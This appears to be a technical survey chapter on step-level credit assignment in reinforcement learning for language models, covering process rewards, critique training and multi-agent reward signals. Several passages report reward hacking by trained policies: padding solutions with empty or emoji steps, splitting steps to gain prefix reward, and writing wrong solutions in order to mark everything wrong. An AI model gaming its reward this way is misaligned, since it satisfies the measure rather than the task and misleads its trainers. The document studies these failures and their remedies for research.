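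In *InT*, the marks never become a reward. The method uses them to write better training text for problems that the policy can't yet solve. On the olympiad-level problems in its training set, more than 80% of groups contained no successful rollout at the start, so GRPO would have learned nothing from them. The method has six steps:

1. The policy, a model with 4 billion parameters, attempts a problem and fails.
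2. The same model compares the failed attempt with a reference solution, checks each step and finds the first error.
3. It proposes a single step to replace the error. The researchers discard any replacement that gives away the final answer.
4. The policy writes 32 continuations from the replacement. The researchers keep the replacement if at least one continuation succeeds.
5. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate the part of its attempt before the error, followed by the replacement.
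6. Ordinary GRPO follows, with uniform credit.

The method relies on comparing two texts being easier than solving the problem. It can also correct the many first errors that come after the 50th step, where a hint from the beginning of the reference solution would help little.

The researchers tested the replacements on 334 problems that the policy had failed in all 128 attempts. The table shows what happened when the policy continued from different points.

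| Starting point of the continuations | Average reward | Problems solved at least once |
|---|---|---|
| The problem alone | 0.10% | 40 |
| Just before the error | 0.07% | 31 |
| Just after the error | 0.07% | 29 |
| After a replacement written without the reference solution | 0.17% | 47 |
| After a replacement written with the reference solution | 1.56% | 80 |
| After a replacement by a 30-billion-parameter model | 2.87% | 101 |

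The reported average reward rises 22-fold, from 0.07% after the error to 1.56% after the replacement. However, the two columns are inconsistent. With 32 continuations per problem, solving 29 of the 334 problems after the error takes at least 29 successes in 10,688 continuations, or 0.27%. If the counts of solved problems are right, the increase is less than sixfold.

The second and third rows are more surprising. Writing the error hardly reduced the chance of success, because the policy would almost certainly have failed anyway. The first error therefore had almost no step credit, and penalizing it would have taught the policy very little. The improvement came from a better step, supplied mainly by the reference solution, that the policy rarely found by itself.

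The choice of text for fine-tuning also mattered. On a set of 235 problems, the model solved 202 after training on the beginning of the attempt plus the replacement. It solved 162 when the researchers left out the beginning, and 111 when they added the rest of a successful continuation. They suspect that copying whole solutions makes the model's later attempts less varied.

Reinforcement learning with the replacements raised the model's score on IMO-AnswerBench, a set of olympiad-level problems, from 11.7% to 25.6%. Reinforcement learning without the replacements raised it to 23.5%, so the replacements account for only about two of the 14 points gained. The test had just 40 problems, which the researchers picked because their answers were easy to check. Averaged over four benchmarks, the model scored 25.1% before training, 32.0% after reinforcement learning alone and 34.9% after the full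 method.

Fine-tuning on the reference solutions themselves did not help. A model trained this way scored 11.6% on IMO-AnswerBench after the same reinforcement learning. These solutions were worded very differently from the model's own, whereas a replacement is usually under 200 tokens long, in an attempt of nearly 7,000.

### Step scores as rewards

A more direct approach is to reward good steps during reinforcement learning. A process reward model, trained to score individual reasoning steps, can supply these rewards. In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) tried adding such a model's scores to the usual reward for a correct answer.

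They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with PPO. With the outcome reward alone, its accuracy on the MATH dataset rose from 24.9% to 30.6%. With the step scores added, accuracy fell to 11.2% after one pass through the training data and kept falling.

The policy had learned to pad its solutions. One task was to find the tenth term of a sequence that begins 1, 3, 9, 15, 25, 35. The policy wrote headings such as "Establish formula" as separate steps, and each scored above 0.9. It then wrote steps containing only a word or an emoji. Even a step with the word "nothing" scored 0.13. The step scores in this solution added up to 146, while a correct answer earned only 5 at the weights of the main experiments.

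Gao and colleagues proposed two remedies. The first, Clip, subtracts a threshold $\eta$ from the score $r_k$ of step $k$ and removes anything above zero:

$$r'_k=\min(r_k-\eta,\,0)$$

A good step then earns nothing, and a poor one costs something. The second remedy, Delta, rewards the difference between neighboring scores:

$$r'_k=r_k-r_{k+1}$$

The next-to-last step keeps its own score and the last step gets zero, so every score after the first cancels and the total is $r_1$.

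Suppose a solution has three real steps that score 0.9 each, followed by 100 empty steps that score 0.13 each. The plain sum is 15.7, of which 13 comes from the empty steps. Clip, with a threshold of 0.5, gives each real step zero and the empty steps a total of −37. Delta gives the whole solution 0.9, no matter how many empty steps follow.

Both remedies stopped the decline. With both in place, adding step scores to the outcome reward raised accuracy to 31.4%, less than a point above training with the outcome reward alone.

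### Rewarding the steps before the first error

Benchmarks for process reward models usually test whether a model can find the first error in a solution. *Save the Good Prefix* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses the model only for this task. Of 3,000 failed rollouts in the paper, 88% had at least one correct step before the first error. On average, this good prefix made up 34% of the steps.

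On eight of the 30 AIME 2025 questions, the policy failed all 32 attempts but succeeded at least once when it continued from one of its own good prefixes. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because 32 continuations from each prefix could give the policy as many as 1,024 extra attempts per question.

In training, a process reward model with 7 billion parameters scores every step of a failed rollout, and the first step below 0.8 counts as the first error. Each token $t$ of rollout $i$ then has the value

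$$A_{i,t}=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the rollout is correct}\\ \alpha & \text{if it failed and the token is in the rewarded prefix}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

with $\alpha=0.5$. The method averages these values within each rollout, then across the group, and subtracts the result from every token's value. It doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

The table shows the resulting advantages in a group of eight rollouts, assuming the rewarded prefix makes up a third of each failed rollout.

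| Correct rollouts | Tokens of a correct rollout | Rewarded prefix of a failed rollout | Rest of a failed rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 8 | none | +0.33 | −0.17 |
| 2 of 8 | +0.63 | +0.13 | −0.38 |
| 5 of 8 | +0.31 | −0.19 | −0.69 |

The policy can thus learn from a group in which every rollout failed. When most rollouts succeed, the good prefix has a negative advantage, though less negative than that of the steps after the error. For stronger starting models, Liu and colleagues recommend raising the prefix's advantage to zero.

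The software recognized steps by markers such as "Step 3", and an early version rewarded every token before the first error. The policy again learned to collect more reward, by splitting a large step that contained an error into many small ones so that more of its text came before the error. Liu and colleagues then stopped rewarding the end of the good prefix, a stretch as long as the prompt. This greatly reduced the number of steps, but they don't expect this cut-off to be the best choice everywhere.

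Average accuracy on eight math benchmarks improved by 1.4 to 1.9 points over GRPO.

| Model | GRPO | Average step score mixed into the outcome reward | Good prefix rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 33.7% | 31.8% | 35.4% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 36.6% | 35.2% | 38.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 42.9% | 39.8% | 44.8% |

For the 8-billion-parameter model, about two thirds of the gain came from one competition, where accuracy rose from 5.4% to 12.9%. The results for mixed rewards were more consistent. When the average step score was added to a rollout's reward, all three models performed worse than they did with GRPO, so the benefit depends on how the method uses the scores.

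### Penalizing every wrong step

*CAPO* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses a general-purpose model with 70 or 72 billion parameters instead of training a process reward model. The model reads each rollout four times, each time listing the numbers of all the wrong steps. CAPO marks a step as wrong if it appears in at least two of the four lists or, in a stricter version, in all four.

The reward of a token is

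$$R_t=W_{\text{whole}}\,r-W_{\text{process}}\,e_t$$

where $r$ is the verifier's verdict (1 or 0), and $e_t$ is 1 if the token belongs to a wrong step and 0 otherwise. The standard weights are 2 for the outcome and 1 for the steps. The method subtracts the average over all tokens in the group and divides by their standard deviation.

The next table shows the rewards after subtracting the average but before the division. It assumes that all rollouts are the same length, and that 20% of the tokens are marked wrong in accepted rollouts and 50% in rejected ones. These percentages are close to the shares of wrong steps in the audit of 1,000 solutions.

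| Token in | Reward | 2 of 8 rollouts accepted | 6 of 8 rollouts accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A correct step of an accepted rollout | 2 | +1.9 | +0.8 |
| A wrong step of an accepted rollout | 1 | +0.9 | −0.2 |
| A correct step of a rejected rollout | 0 | −0.1 | −1.2 |
| A wrong step of a rejected rollout | −1 | −1.1 | −2.2 |

On a hard problem, the update nearly stops discouraging correct steps in failed rollouts, but it still reinforces wrong steps in successful ones. On an easy problem, it discourages wrong steps in successful rollouts, but also correct steps in the few failed ones. FAPO similarly switches from reinforcing flawed successes to discouraging them, but it applies the change to whole rollouts rather than individual steps.

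With step penalties and majority voting, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 34.8% on four math benchmarks, compared with 31.2% with GRPO. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model averaged 23.7%, compared with 21.6% with GRPO. The Qwen baseline was weak, though, because GRPO had not improved on the 31.3% the model scored after supervised fine-tuning. On three tests outside mathematics, the Qwen model did no better with step penalties than with GRPO.

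The weights determine whether the policy learns to solve problems or to avoid penalties. Xie, Shi and colleagues found that when the step penalty was too strong, responses grew into long series of simple, correct steps. The average reward per token rose, but accuracy fell. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, raising the penalty from 1 to 5 lowered average accuracy on three math benchmarks from 30.2% to 26.2%.

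This can happen even when a program checks the steps against a reference. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) trained a model with half a billion parameters on GSM8K. They rewarded the share of its steps that matched the calculations in the reference solution, and penalized solutions more than 1.5 times as long as the reference. Accuracy reached 63.7%, compared with 53.8% when they rewarded only the final answer.

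In the paper's measurements, training on step rewards alone made the reasoning less valid, although its abstract also lists more valid reasoning as a benefit of step rewards. On 45 questions, 22% of the solutions were logically valid after this training, compared with 40% after training on outcomes and 56% before training. These solutions were also the longest, differing from the reference length by about 6.5 steps on average. A mixture of 90% step reward and 10% outcome reward gave 61.1% accuracy and 60% valid solutions. With only 10% step reward, accuracy was 49.3%, lower than with no step reward, so the effect of the mixture is hard to predict from these runs.

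This reward depends on individual steps, but it is still one number per rollout, and GRPO gives it to every token. The higher accuracy therefore comes from a more informative score for the whole rollout rather than more precise credit within it.

### What labels from continuations measure

A process reward model learns from labeled steps. Human labels are expensive, so many researchers generate labels automatically. A labeling model writes several continuations from each step, and the step counts as correct if at least one of them reaches the right answer.

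Such a label shows whether the labeling model can finish the problem from that point, which can differ from whether the step is right. *SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways this happens. A weak labeling model may fail after a correct step, making that step look wrong, and a strong one may correct an earlier error, making the wrong step look right.

Sampling more continuations doesn't fix this. Suppose the labeling model reaches the right answer in 10% of its continuations from a certain wrong step, and in 5% of its continuations from a certain correct step on a hard problem. With eight continuations per step, it labels the wrong step "correct" 57% of the time and the correct step "wrong" 66% of the time. With 32, it mislabels the correct step only 19% of the time, but it mislabels the wrong step 97% of the time.

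A process reward model trained on another model's continuations may measure neither whether a step is correct nor how much credit it deserves under the current policy. VinePPO avoids this problem because it samples continuations from the policy itself.

Ding, Shi and colleagues compared labels from four models with human labels in ProcessBench, a collection of 3,400 solutions in which people marked the first error. Labels that placed the error too early were mostly on questions the labeling model rarely solved. With a strong Qwen model, labels that placed the error too late were mostly on questions the model usually solved, and they often missed by only a step or two.

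### Cleaning the labels

SCAN uses these patterns to reduce the noise. It keeps only questions that the labeling model solves often enough. It accepts successful solutions to these questions as correct without labeling their steps, and writes continuations only for failed ones. For the two steps before the first point from which every continuation failed, it replaces the yes-or-no label with

$$\hat y=\min\left(\frac{c}{s},\,1\right)$$

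where $c$ is the share of successful continuations after the step and $s$ is the labeling model's success rate on the whole question.

Suppose two of eight continuations succeed, so $c$ is 0.25. If the labeling model normally solves the question 80% of the time, the label is 0.31, because the step seems to have made success much less likely. If it normally solves the question only 30% of the time, the label is 0.83. The yes-or-no label would be 1 in both cases.

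A model's F1 score on ProcessBench is the harmonic mean of how often it finds the exact first error in a flawed solution and how often it recognizes a correct solution as correct. Ding, Shi and colleagues report an increase from 19.9 to 59.1. But the 19.9 comes from a Qwen model that was only prompted to look for errors, so the increase includes the benefit of training on any step labels. The same base model scored 28.9 after training on an older set of automatic labels and 56.5 after training on human labels.

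The two models also make different kinds of errors, which the average doesn't show. The SCAN model reported an error in 52% of correct solutions to olympiad problems, compared with 13% for the model trained on human labels. It found more of the real errors, 44% compared with 36%, but penalties based on its reports would often discourage correct steps.

*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) deals with repaired errors more directly. A second model checks whether each successful continuation explicitly corrects the step being labeled. If it does, the continuation counts as a failure for that step. With solutions from one 7-billion-parameter model, this raised the share of labels that matched human judgment from 61% to 68%.

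The method then trains a process reward model on these labels. Where the model's score differs greatly from a label, the method replaces the label with the score and repeats the training. On ProcessBench, the average F1 score was 30.4 with the original labels, 44.3 after the check for repaired errors and 57.4 after the repeated training. The justification for preferring the model's score is that few labels are wrong by this stage. But when tested against human labels, roughly 30% still differed, so the method could also turn the model's mistakes into labels.

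Better error detection helped only modestly when these models chose among finished solutions. Xie, Xu and colleagues sampled eight solutions per problem from a policy and used the process reward model to pick one. Average accuracy was 71.5% with the original labels and 75.9% with the full method. A majority vote over the eight answers reached 75.8%, and a single solution generated by always taking the policy's most likely next token reached 72.7%. Picking among a few ordinary solutions is also an easier test than reinforcement learning, where thousands of updates to the policy could exploit a weakness in the reward model. The models that Gao and colleagues tested had also been useful for selecting solutions.

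### Rewarding the critic

The policy can also learn to mark solutions itself. In *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a policy critique its own solutions and trained it on both solving and critiquing. A critique received a reward of 0.7 if its final verdict on the solution was right and 0 otherwise. On five math benchmarks, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 59.3% after this combined training and 56.7% after ordinary training on the same problems.

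The reward for a critique is much noisier than the reward for a solution. A critique with worthless reasoning still reaches the right verdict half the time by guessing, so J is at most 0.5, as with two-option questions.

To reduce this noise, Yang, Wang and colleagues have the policy use the critique to revise the solution. If $k$ of $n$ revised solutions are correct, the critique receives an extra reward of $0.7k/n$ when its verdict was "wrong" and $0.1k/n$ when its verdict was "correct". A critique that identifies the real error should lead to better revisions than one whose verdict was a guess. Even with a single revision per critique, both solutions and critiques improved on MATH-500.

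The correction introduces a bias of its own. Suppose revisions always preserve a correct answer and never repair a wrong one. The verdict "wrong" then earns 0.7 whether or not the solution is correct, while the verdict "correct" earns 0.8 for a correct solution and nothing for a wrong one. To maximize its reward, the policy should therefore call a solution correct only if it is at least 87.5% sure.

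The failure was more serious when Yang, Wang and colleagues trained only the critiques, using fresh solutions from the policy. The policy learned to write wrong solutions and then mark every solution as wrong. Critique training worked much better with a fixed set of solutions, which the policy couldn't make easier to judge. In the combined training, fresh solutions worked better because the policy also earned a reward for solving the problem.

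### Critical steps change during training

Even perfect marks can become outdated. Deng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Offline-Online Curriculum RL for Multimodal Reasoning*, look for critical steps in solutions to problems that combine images and text. They add the steps of a solution to the prompt one at a time and sample several answers after each. If $p_i$ is the chance of a correct answer after step $i$, the step's score is

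$$K_i=p_i\ln\frac{p_i}{p_{i-1}}+(1-p_i)\ln\frac{1-p_i}{1-p_{i-1}}$$

This formula measures how much the step changed the odds of a correct answer. It gives extra weight to steps that make an almost hopeless problem solvable. A rise in the chance of a correct answer from 1% to 10% scores 0.14, about nine times as much as a rise from 50% to 59%. A large drop would also get a high value, so the score has to be combined with the direction of the change.

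Deng and colleagues report that the positions and types of the critical steps change as the model improves. They therefore alternate between identifying these steps and training on them, using the updated model each time.

Li's seven-step chain, in which every step must be right, suggests how the critical steps shift during training. When the policy's chance of getting each step right rises from 50% to 90%, the last step's share of the reward variance falls from about half to 19%, and the first step's share rises from less than 1% to 10%. As the later steps become reliable, critical steps should appear less often near the answer and more often in the middle and at the beginning. A list of critical steps made before training would keep directing credit to the end of the solution, where the policy has less and less to learn.

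### Denser signals and new errors

A step judge doesn't have to be very accurate to add information. In the audit of 1,000 solutions, the outcome reward has a J of only about 0.31 when used to judge single steps. A model that catches 60% of wrong steps and wrongly flags 20% of correct ones would do better, with a J of 0.4. This comparison covers only whether steps are correct, not how much credit they deserve.

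The judge's errors are more dangerous because they depend on what the policy writes. A policy gains nothing from adding empty steps to a failed solution under an outcome reward, but policies trained with step rewards padded their solutions, split their steps and wrote long series of easy steps. With Step-wise Rubric Rewards, the policy also put all its reasoning under one heading, and in FAPO's test of rewards for steps before the first error, the policy left out uncertain steps.

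The more successful designs limit what a policy can gain in this way. InT gives no reward for the marks, and Delta makes the total independent of the number of steps. With CAPO's standard weights, every token of an accepted rollout earns more than any token of a rejected one. These limits also restrict how much the policy can learn from the marks, which may be one reason the gains over ordinary reinforcement learning are mostly between one and four points.

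Step marks can also reduce the effect of some verifier errors. Suppose the verifier rejects a correct rollout and the judge finds no mistake in it. In the group with two accepted rollouts, CAPO would give the rejected rollout's steps an advantage of about −0.1 before the division, so the update would hardly discourage them. The formula in *Save the Good Prefix* would count nearly the whole rollout as a good prefix and give it a reward of 0.5 instead of zero.

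Wrong acceptances are harder to repair. *Save the Good Prefix* examines only rejected rollouts, so every step of a wrongly accepted rollout gets the full reward, including the fatal step. CAPO can reduce the fatal step's reward from 2 to 1, but on a hard problem the update still reinforces that step.

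## Long agent runs and teams that share one reward

Most of the evidence on step credit so far comes from math problems that one model solves alone, where nothing outside the text affects the result. An agent that searches the web or edits files gets replies it can't control, and an agent in a team depends on what its teammates write. Both add chance to the outcome reward and make it harder to rerun an attempt from the middle.

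### When the log leaves something out

Zhang's survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* describes how an agent's environment adds its own randomness. A service may time out, a web page may change between visits, and a program may give different results on two runs. A good action therefore sometimes ends in failure for reasons unrelated to the policy.

Sampling continuations can average this out only if someone can restore the environment, which is possible for files in a sandbox but usually not for a live website or a human user. Of the 42 credit assignment methods that Zhang examined in full, 19 explicitly address the limits of replay, and 10 explicitly address the agent's partial view of its environment.

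If nobody can restore the earlier state, logs of past runs may not be enough to tell even whether a step helped or harmed. Zhang proves this with an example of two worlds. In both, the log contains the same text before every decision, a hidden coin flip then decides whether the agent takes action 1 or action 0, and every run succeeds. The worlds differ only in what the other action would have led to. The table gives one such pair.

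| Hidden coin | Action taken | Result | Other action, world 1 | Other action, world 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Success | Failure | Success |
| 0 | 0 | Success | Success | Failure |

In world 1, action 1 would always succeed and action 0 would succeed half the time, so choosing action 1 instead raises the chance of success by 50 percentage points. In world 2, the same choice lowers the chance by 50 points. The logs from the two worlds are identical, so no method that uses only the text, the actions and the results can distinguish them.

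The example works because the coin affects both the action and the result. This can't happen if the policy picks its action at random, with probabilities that depend only on text in the log. In that case, the policy gradient is correct on average, however unpredictable the environment is. It can be wrong on average when the log omits something that influenced the agent, such as a screenshot or the contents of its memory. Zhang also shows that restoring the full state and trying both actions gives the correct difference in results on average.

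### Credit for whole turns

Many methods for agents assign credit to turns instead of tokens. AgentPRM, for example, trains a critic to predict success after each turn. According to Zhang, it was eight times as sample-efficient as training on labels from sampled continuations. This fits Wei and colleagues' terminal-agent runs, where a critic helped most with small batches. Another method in the survey, TARL, has a language model judge each turn. It raised the pass rate on τ-bench, a benchmark for tool-using agents, by more than 6% over strong baselines.

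Group-in-Group Policy Optimization (GiGPO) finds states that several rollouts share and compares the actions taken there by how those rollouts ended (*GraphHCA*, 2026). It needs no critic or extra rollouts. Suppose five of eight shopping agents reach the same page. Three click on A, and two of those three succeed. The remaining two click on B, and both fail. The success rate from this page is 40%, so before any division by the standard deviation, A gets an average advantage of +0.27 and B gets −0.40.

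Such a comparison is only possible when rollouts reach the same state, and it often uses only a few rollouts. Two pages that look the same may also represent different states, for example if the shopping carts contain different items.

Hindsight credit assignment works backward from the result. By Bayes' rule, for an action $a$ in state $s$,

$$\frac{P(\text{success}\mid s,a)}{P(\text{success}\mid s)}=\frac{P(a\mid s,\text{success})}{\pi(a\mid s)}$$

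where $\pi(a\mid s)$ is the policy's usual probability of taking the action. Suppose the policy chooses a certain tool 20% of the time, but 40% of its successful rollouts contain that choice. The choice then doubles the chance of success. If that chance was 30% before, it is now 60%, and the step credit is +0.30.

It is hard to estimate how common the action is among successes, because long runs rarely pass through exactly the same state twice. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) proposes HCAPO, which runs the policy's own model a second time with the outcome included in its input and uses the resulting probabilities. This takes much less compute than generating new continuations. According to the paper, however, small models may give imprecise credit, and a prompt containing the outcome differs from the policy's usual inputs.

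Zhang adds that knowing the outcome alone doesn't separate luck from cause. An agent may reasonably call a service just before the service goes down, but a model told that the run failed may attribute the failure to that call. HCAPO's credit is therefore only the model's estimate until someone checks it against restored runs.

### The echo trap

Long runs with one final reward can also lead agents to collapse into repetition. Zhang reports that RAGEN, an earlier study of agent training, observed agents repeating the same safe actions and named this the echo trap. Zhang attributes it to updates that were too noisy to distinguish productive actions from redundant ones.

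Uniform credit makes this plausible, because a useless repetition may become common by chance before its positive and negative credit even out. The rollouts in a group then resemble each other and more often get equal rewards, so GRPO has little training signal and no strong pressure to restore variety.

It is unclear how general the problem is. Zhang treats it as a failure in one study and notes that noise depends on the baseline and how actions vary together, as well as the number of turns.

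### One reward for a whole team

Some systems divide a task among several models, or among copies of one model with different instructions. A second survey by the same author, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026), cites the Chinese company Moonshot's claim that its Kimi K2.6 system can coordinate up to 300 agents over 4,000 steps.

With shared reward, every agent receives the team's outcome reward. Credit is then uniform across agents as well as across each agent's steps, so a single verifier error distorts every agent's update. Chance variation in any agent's performance also adds noise to the others' updates.

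*Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (Ben-Gal and Tong, 2026) compares shared reward with two alternatives. In the main setting, a pool of agents answers the same question and a router picks one answer to submit. The first alternative, winner-take-all, gives the reward only to the agent whose answer the router picked. The second, a contribution signal, gives each agent the team's reward minus a baseline that doesn't depend on that agent's answer.

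In their example, the router picks agent 1's answer 80% of the time and agent 2's the other 20%. Agent 1's contribution is the pair's average reward minus what agent 2 would earn alone.

| Who is right | Shared reward, on average | Winner-take-all pays agent 1 | Agent 1's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Only agent 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | +0.8 |
| Only agent 2 | 0.2 | 0 | −0.8 |

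When both agents are right, agent 1 adds nothing, but winner-take-all still gives it a reward of 0.8. If the router's choice depends on the answers, agent 1 can increase its reward by writing answers that the router is more likely to pick. Raising its share of the picks from 80% to 90% would raise its reward to 0.9, while the team's reward stayed at 1. Ben-Gal and Tong prove that the bias of winner-take-all is exactly the reward that an agent takes from its competitors in this way. The bias disappears if the router ignores the content of the answers.

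Shared reward and contribution signals don't have this bias. They produce the same average update, for the same reason that subtracting a baseline doesn't change a single model's average update. A contribution signal can therefore help only by reducing noise.

A contribution can also reasonably be defined in more than one way. Removal deletes the agent and runs the remaining team. Retention keeps the agent but replaces its answer with the average over answers it might have written. Suppose agent 1 is right 60% of the time and the router's probabilities are fixed. Under retention, a correct answer from agent 1 contributes 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32, whether or not agent 2 is right. Under removal, it contributes 0.8 if agent 2 is wrong and nothing if agent 2 is right.

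Ben-Gal and Tong prove that no fixed number per agent can account for the value of every possible group if the agents interact. If a planner and a solver achieve nothing alone but always succeed together, removing either one lowers the reward from 1 to 0, so their two contributions add up to 2.

### Three sources of noise in a team

Ben-Gal and Tong split the noise in an agent's update into three parts:

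$$\underbrace{\operatorname{tr}\operatorname{Cov}\left(\Psi(\bar g-B^\star)\right)}_{\text{irreducible}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[\bar\omega(\beta-B^\star)^2\right]}_{\text{baseline mismatch}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[\omega\zeta^2\right]}_{\text{estimation noise}}$$

Here $\Psi$ is the gradient of the log-probability of the agent's output, $\omega$ is the squared length of $\Psi$, and $\bar\omega$ is the average of $\omega$ for the prompt. The term $\bar g$ is the average reward given all agents' outputs. $B^\star$ is the best baseline that ignores the agent's own output, and $\beta$ is the baseline the signal uses. The last term, $\zeta$, is random error in the signal, which for shared reward comes from the router's random pick.

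The irreducible part is the same for every signal of this form, so a signal beats shared reward if its mismatch and estimation noise add up to less than shared reward's.

Team size can change the sources of the reward's variance without changing the total. For example, if the router picks an answer at random and each agent is right half of the time, independently of the others, the variance is 0.25 for a team of any size, but its sources change as the team grows.

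| Source of variance in the reward | 3 agents | 9 agents |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own answer | 0.028 | 0.003 |
| The other agents' answers | 0.056 | 0.025 |
| The router's pick | 0.167 | 0.222 |

These figures are calculated from the assumptions, not measured in an experiment. If all gradients have about the same length, the rows correspond to the three parts of the formula for shared reward with the prompt's average reward as the baseline. The agent's own answer accounts for 1/9 of the variance in a team of three and 1/81 in a team of nine. A contribution signal therefore has more noise to remove in a larger team.

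### Training teams of three and nine

Ben-Gal and Tong tested this on GSM8K with agents based on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. They measured each signal's noise as the average squared size of an agent's update, relative to that average under shared reward. The noise of the exact removal contribution was 0.37. However, calculating this contribution requires grading every answer, and during training the verifier grades only the one the router picks.

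Their first estimate from the available grades had a noise of 1.90 early in training and 15.4 later. It divides by the router's probabilities of picking each answer, some of which become very small once the router is confident. A hybrid signal without this division had a noise of 0.73. Dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, raised the hybrid signal's noise to 1.92, above that of shared reward, so the benefit doesn't automatically carry over to GRPO.

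With three agents, the hybrid signal did not improve training over shared reward, although it was less noisy. Over seven runs per signal, accuracy rose by 3.3 percentage points with the hybrid signal, 4.6 with shared reward and 3.4 with the removal estimate. Shared reward was only about 1.4 times as noisy as the hybrid signal.

For the larger teams, Ben-Gal and Tong made three identical copies of an agent and trained each with a different signal. The copies had the same starting weights, prompts, picked answers and rewards, so chance differences in the team's results could not favor one copy. The router picked at random, which removed the bias of winner-take-all and kept the removal estimate from dividing by tiny probabilities. When a grade was missing, the estimate used the share of other answers that gave the same final number. For one agent role, the estimate's noise relative to shared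 reward was 0.41 in a team of three, 0.15 in a team of six and 0.09 in a team of nine.

The table shows the average change in accuracy in percentage points and, in parentheses, the number of copies that collapsed. A copy counts as collapsed if its accuracy ended more than five points below the untrained agent's.

| Learning rate | Shared reward | Winner-take-all | Contribution signal |
|---|---|---|---|
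| $5\times10^{-6}$ | +0.3 (0 of 10) | +2.1 (0 of 10) | +4.6 (0 of 10) |
| $1\times10^{-5}$ | +2.8 (0 of 10) | +6.5 (0 of 10) | +4.9 (0 of 10) |
| $2\times10^{-5}$ | −11.7 (4 of 10) | +2.4 (1 of 10) | +8.3 (0 of 10) |
| $4\times10^{-5}$ | −45.2 (6 of 6) | −10.9 (3 of 6) | −7.5 (3 of 6) |
| $8\times10^{-5}$ | −58.4 (6 of 6) | −56.0 (6 of 6) | −49.7 (5 of 6) |

Ben-Gal and Tong chose the three lowest learning rates for the main test in advance, and at those rates the contribution signal beat shared reward in 24 of 30 comparisons. It also tolerated a learning rate twice as high as shared reward did, but above that it collapsed too. With each signal at its own best rate, the contribution signal gained 5.5 points more, though the 95% interval runs from 0.1 to 20.0.

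The contribution signal beat winner-take-all in 21 of 30 comparisons, which could still be chance. The router chose at random, which gave winner-take-all an advantage, while a real router would usually take the answers into account. In eight small simulated systems where Ben-Gal and Tong could calculate the gradients exactly, winner-take-all always ended below shared reward.

The verifier on GSM8K only compares numbers, so these collapses probably came from noisy updates and large steps rather than from exploiting a faulty verifier. The nine agents answered without reading each other's work, so the result provides little evidence about teams in which one agent's message changes what the next one does.

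### An agent that works mostly in failing runs

Teams that do exchange messages can become unstable for another reason. In *Dr. MAS* (Feng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), the problem is that GRPO uses one mean and one standard deviation for all agents, although some agents act more often in failed rollouts than in successful ones. If $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the group's mean and standard deviation, and $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are the same quantities averaged over the steps of agent $k$, then the squared size of that agent's gradient grows roughly by the factor

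$$\frac{\sigma_k^2+(\mu_k-\mu)^2}{\sigma^2}$$

Suppose six of eight rollouts succeed, and a search agent acts once in each successful rollout but ten times in each failed one because the team keeps looking. The group's mean reward is 0.75, but the mean over the search agent's 26 steps is 0.23, which makes the factor about 2.4. GRPO assigns an advantage of −1.73 to the 20 steps from failed rollouts and +0.58 to the other six, so the update lowers the probability of most of the search agent's actions.

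Feng and colleagues normalize each agent's rewards with that agent's own mean and standard deviation. Steps in failed rollouts then get a normalized reward of −0.55 and those in successful ones get +1.83, which balances the positive and negative updates. In their experiments, this removed most of the sudden jumps in gradient size. Accuracy averaged over 16 attempts rose by 5.6% on math and 15.2% on search tasks compared with ordinary GRPO.

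These gains come from better scaling, since all of an agent's steps in a rollout still get the same credit. If an agent acts only in failed rollouts, all its advantages become zero. This protects an agent that the others call only in emergencies, but the agent also learns nothing from those failures.

### Replacing a message and running the team again

To estimate how much credit a single message deserves, one can replace it, let the rest of the team continue, and compare the results. Among 84 works and systems in the survey of agent teams, Zhang found only one method, C3, that explicitly estimates credit for messages this way. *The Trace Is the State* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes C3 as VinePPO's idea applied to teams.

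At a chosen point, the same agent writes $n$ alternative messages. The rest of the team finishes the task several times after each one. If $\hat Q_j$ is the average reward after message $j$, its credit is

$$\hat A_j=\hat Q_j-\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{k\neq j}\hat Q_k$$

or its own average minus that of the alternatives. Suppose a planner writes two plans and a solver writes four solutions for each. Three solutions succeed after plan A and one after plan B, so the plans get +0.5 and −0.5. The solver's credit comes from comparing solutions to the same plan. The one success after plan B gets +1, because the other three failed, while each success after plan A gets only +0.33. Under shared reward, plan B would get positive credit in the run where a good solution rescued it.

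The estimate is right on average only if the log contains everything that affects the rest of the run, or if someone can resample the missing random parts. Teams that work only through recorded text meet this condition, apart from the small replay noise that Matteson measured. A changing website or an unrecorded memory breaks it, as in the example of the two worlds.

With $n$ messages and $c$ continuations per message, the variance of the credit is $\sigma^2n/(c(n-1))$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the reward after a given message. The number of agents doesn't appear in the formula. For four messages with four continuations each and a success rate of 50%, the standard error of the credit is 29 percentage points.

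Chen, Sun and colleagues split the continuations in half and checked whether the messages ranked in the same order in both halves. The table gives the rank correlation for the opening message of six kinds of team, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

| Team | Agreement between the two halves |
|---|---|
| Chain of 2 agents | 0.64 |
| Chain of 3 agents | 0.16 |
| Conversation of 4 turns | 0.46 |
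| Planner, 2 parallel solvers and an integrator | 0.28 |
| Chain of 5 agents | 0.15 |
| Chain of 10 agents | 0.01 |

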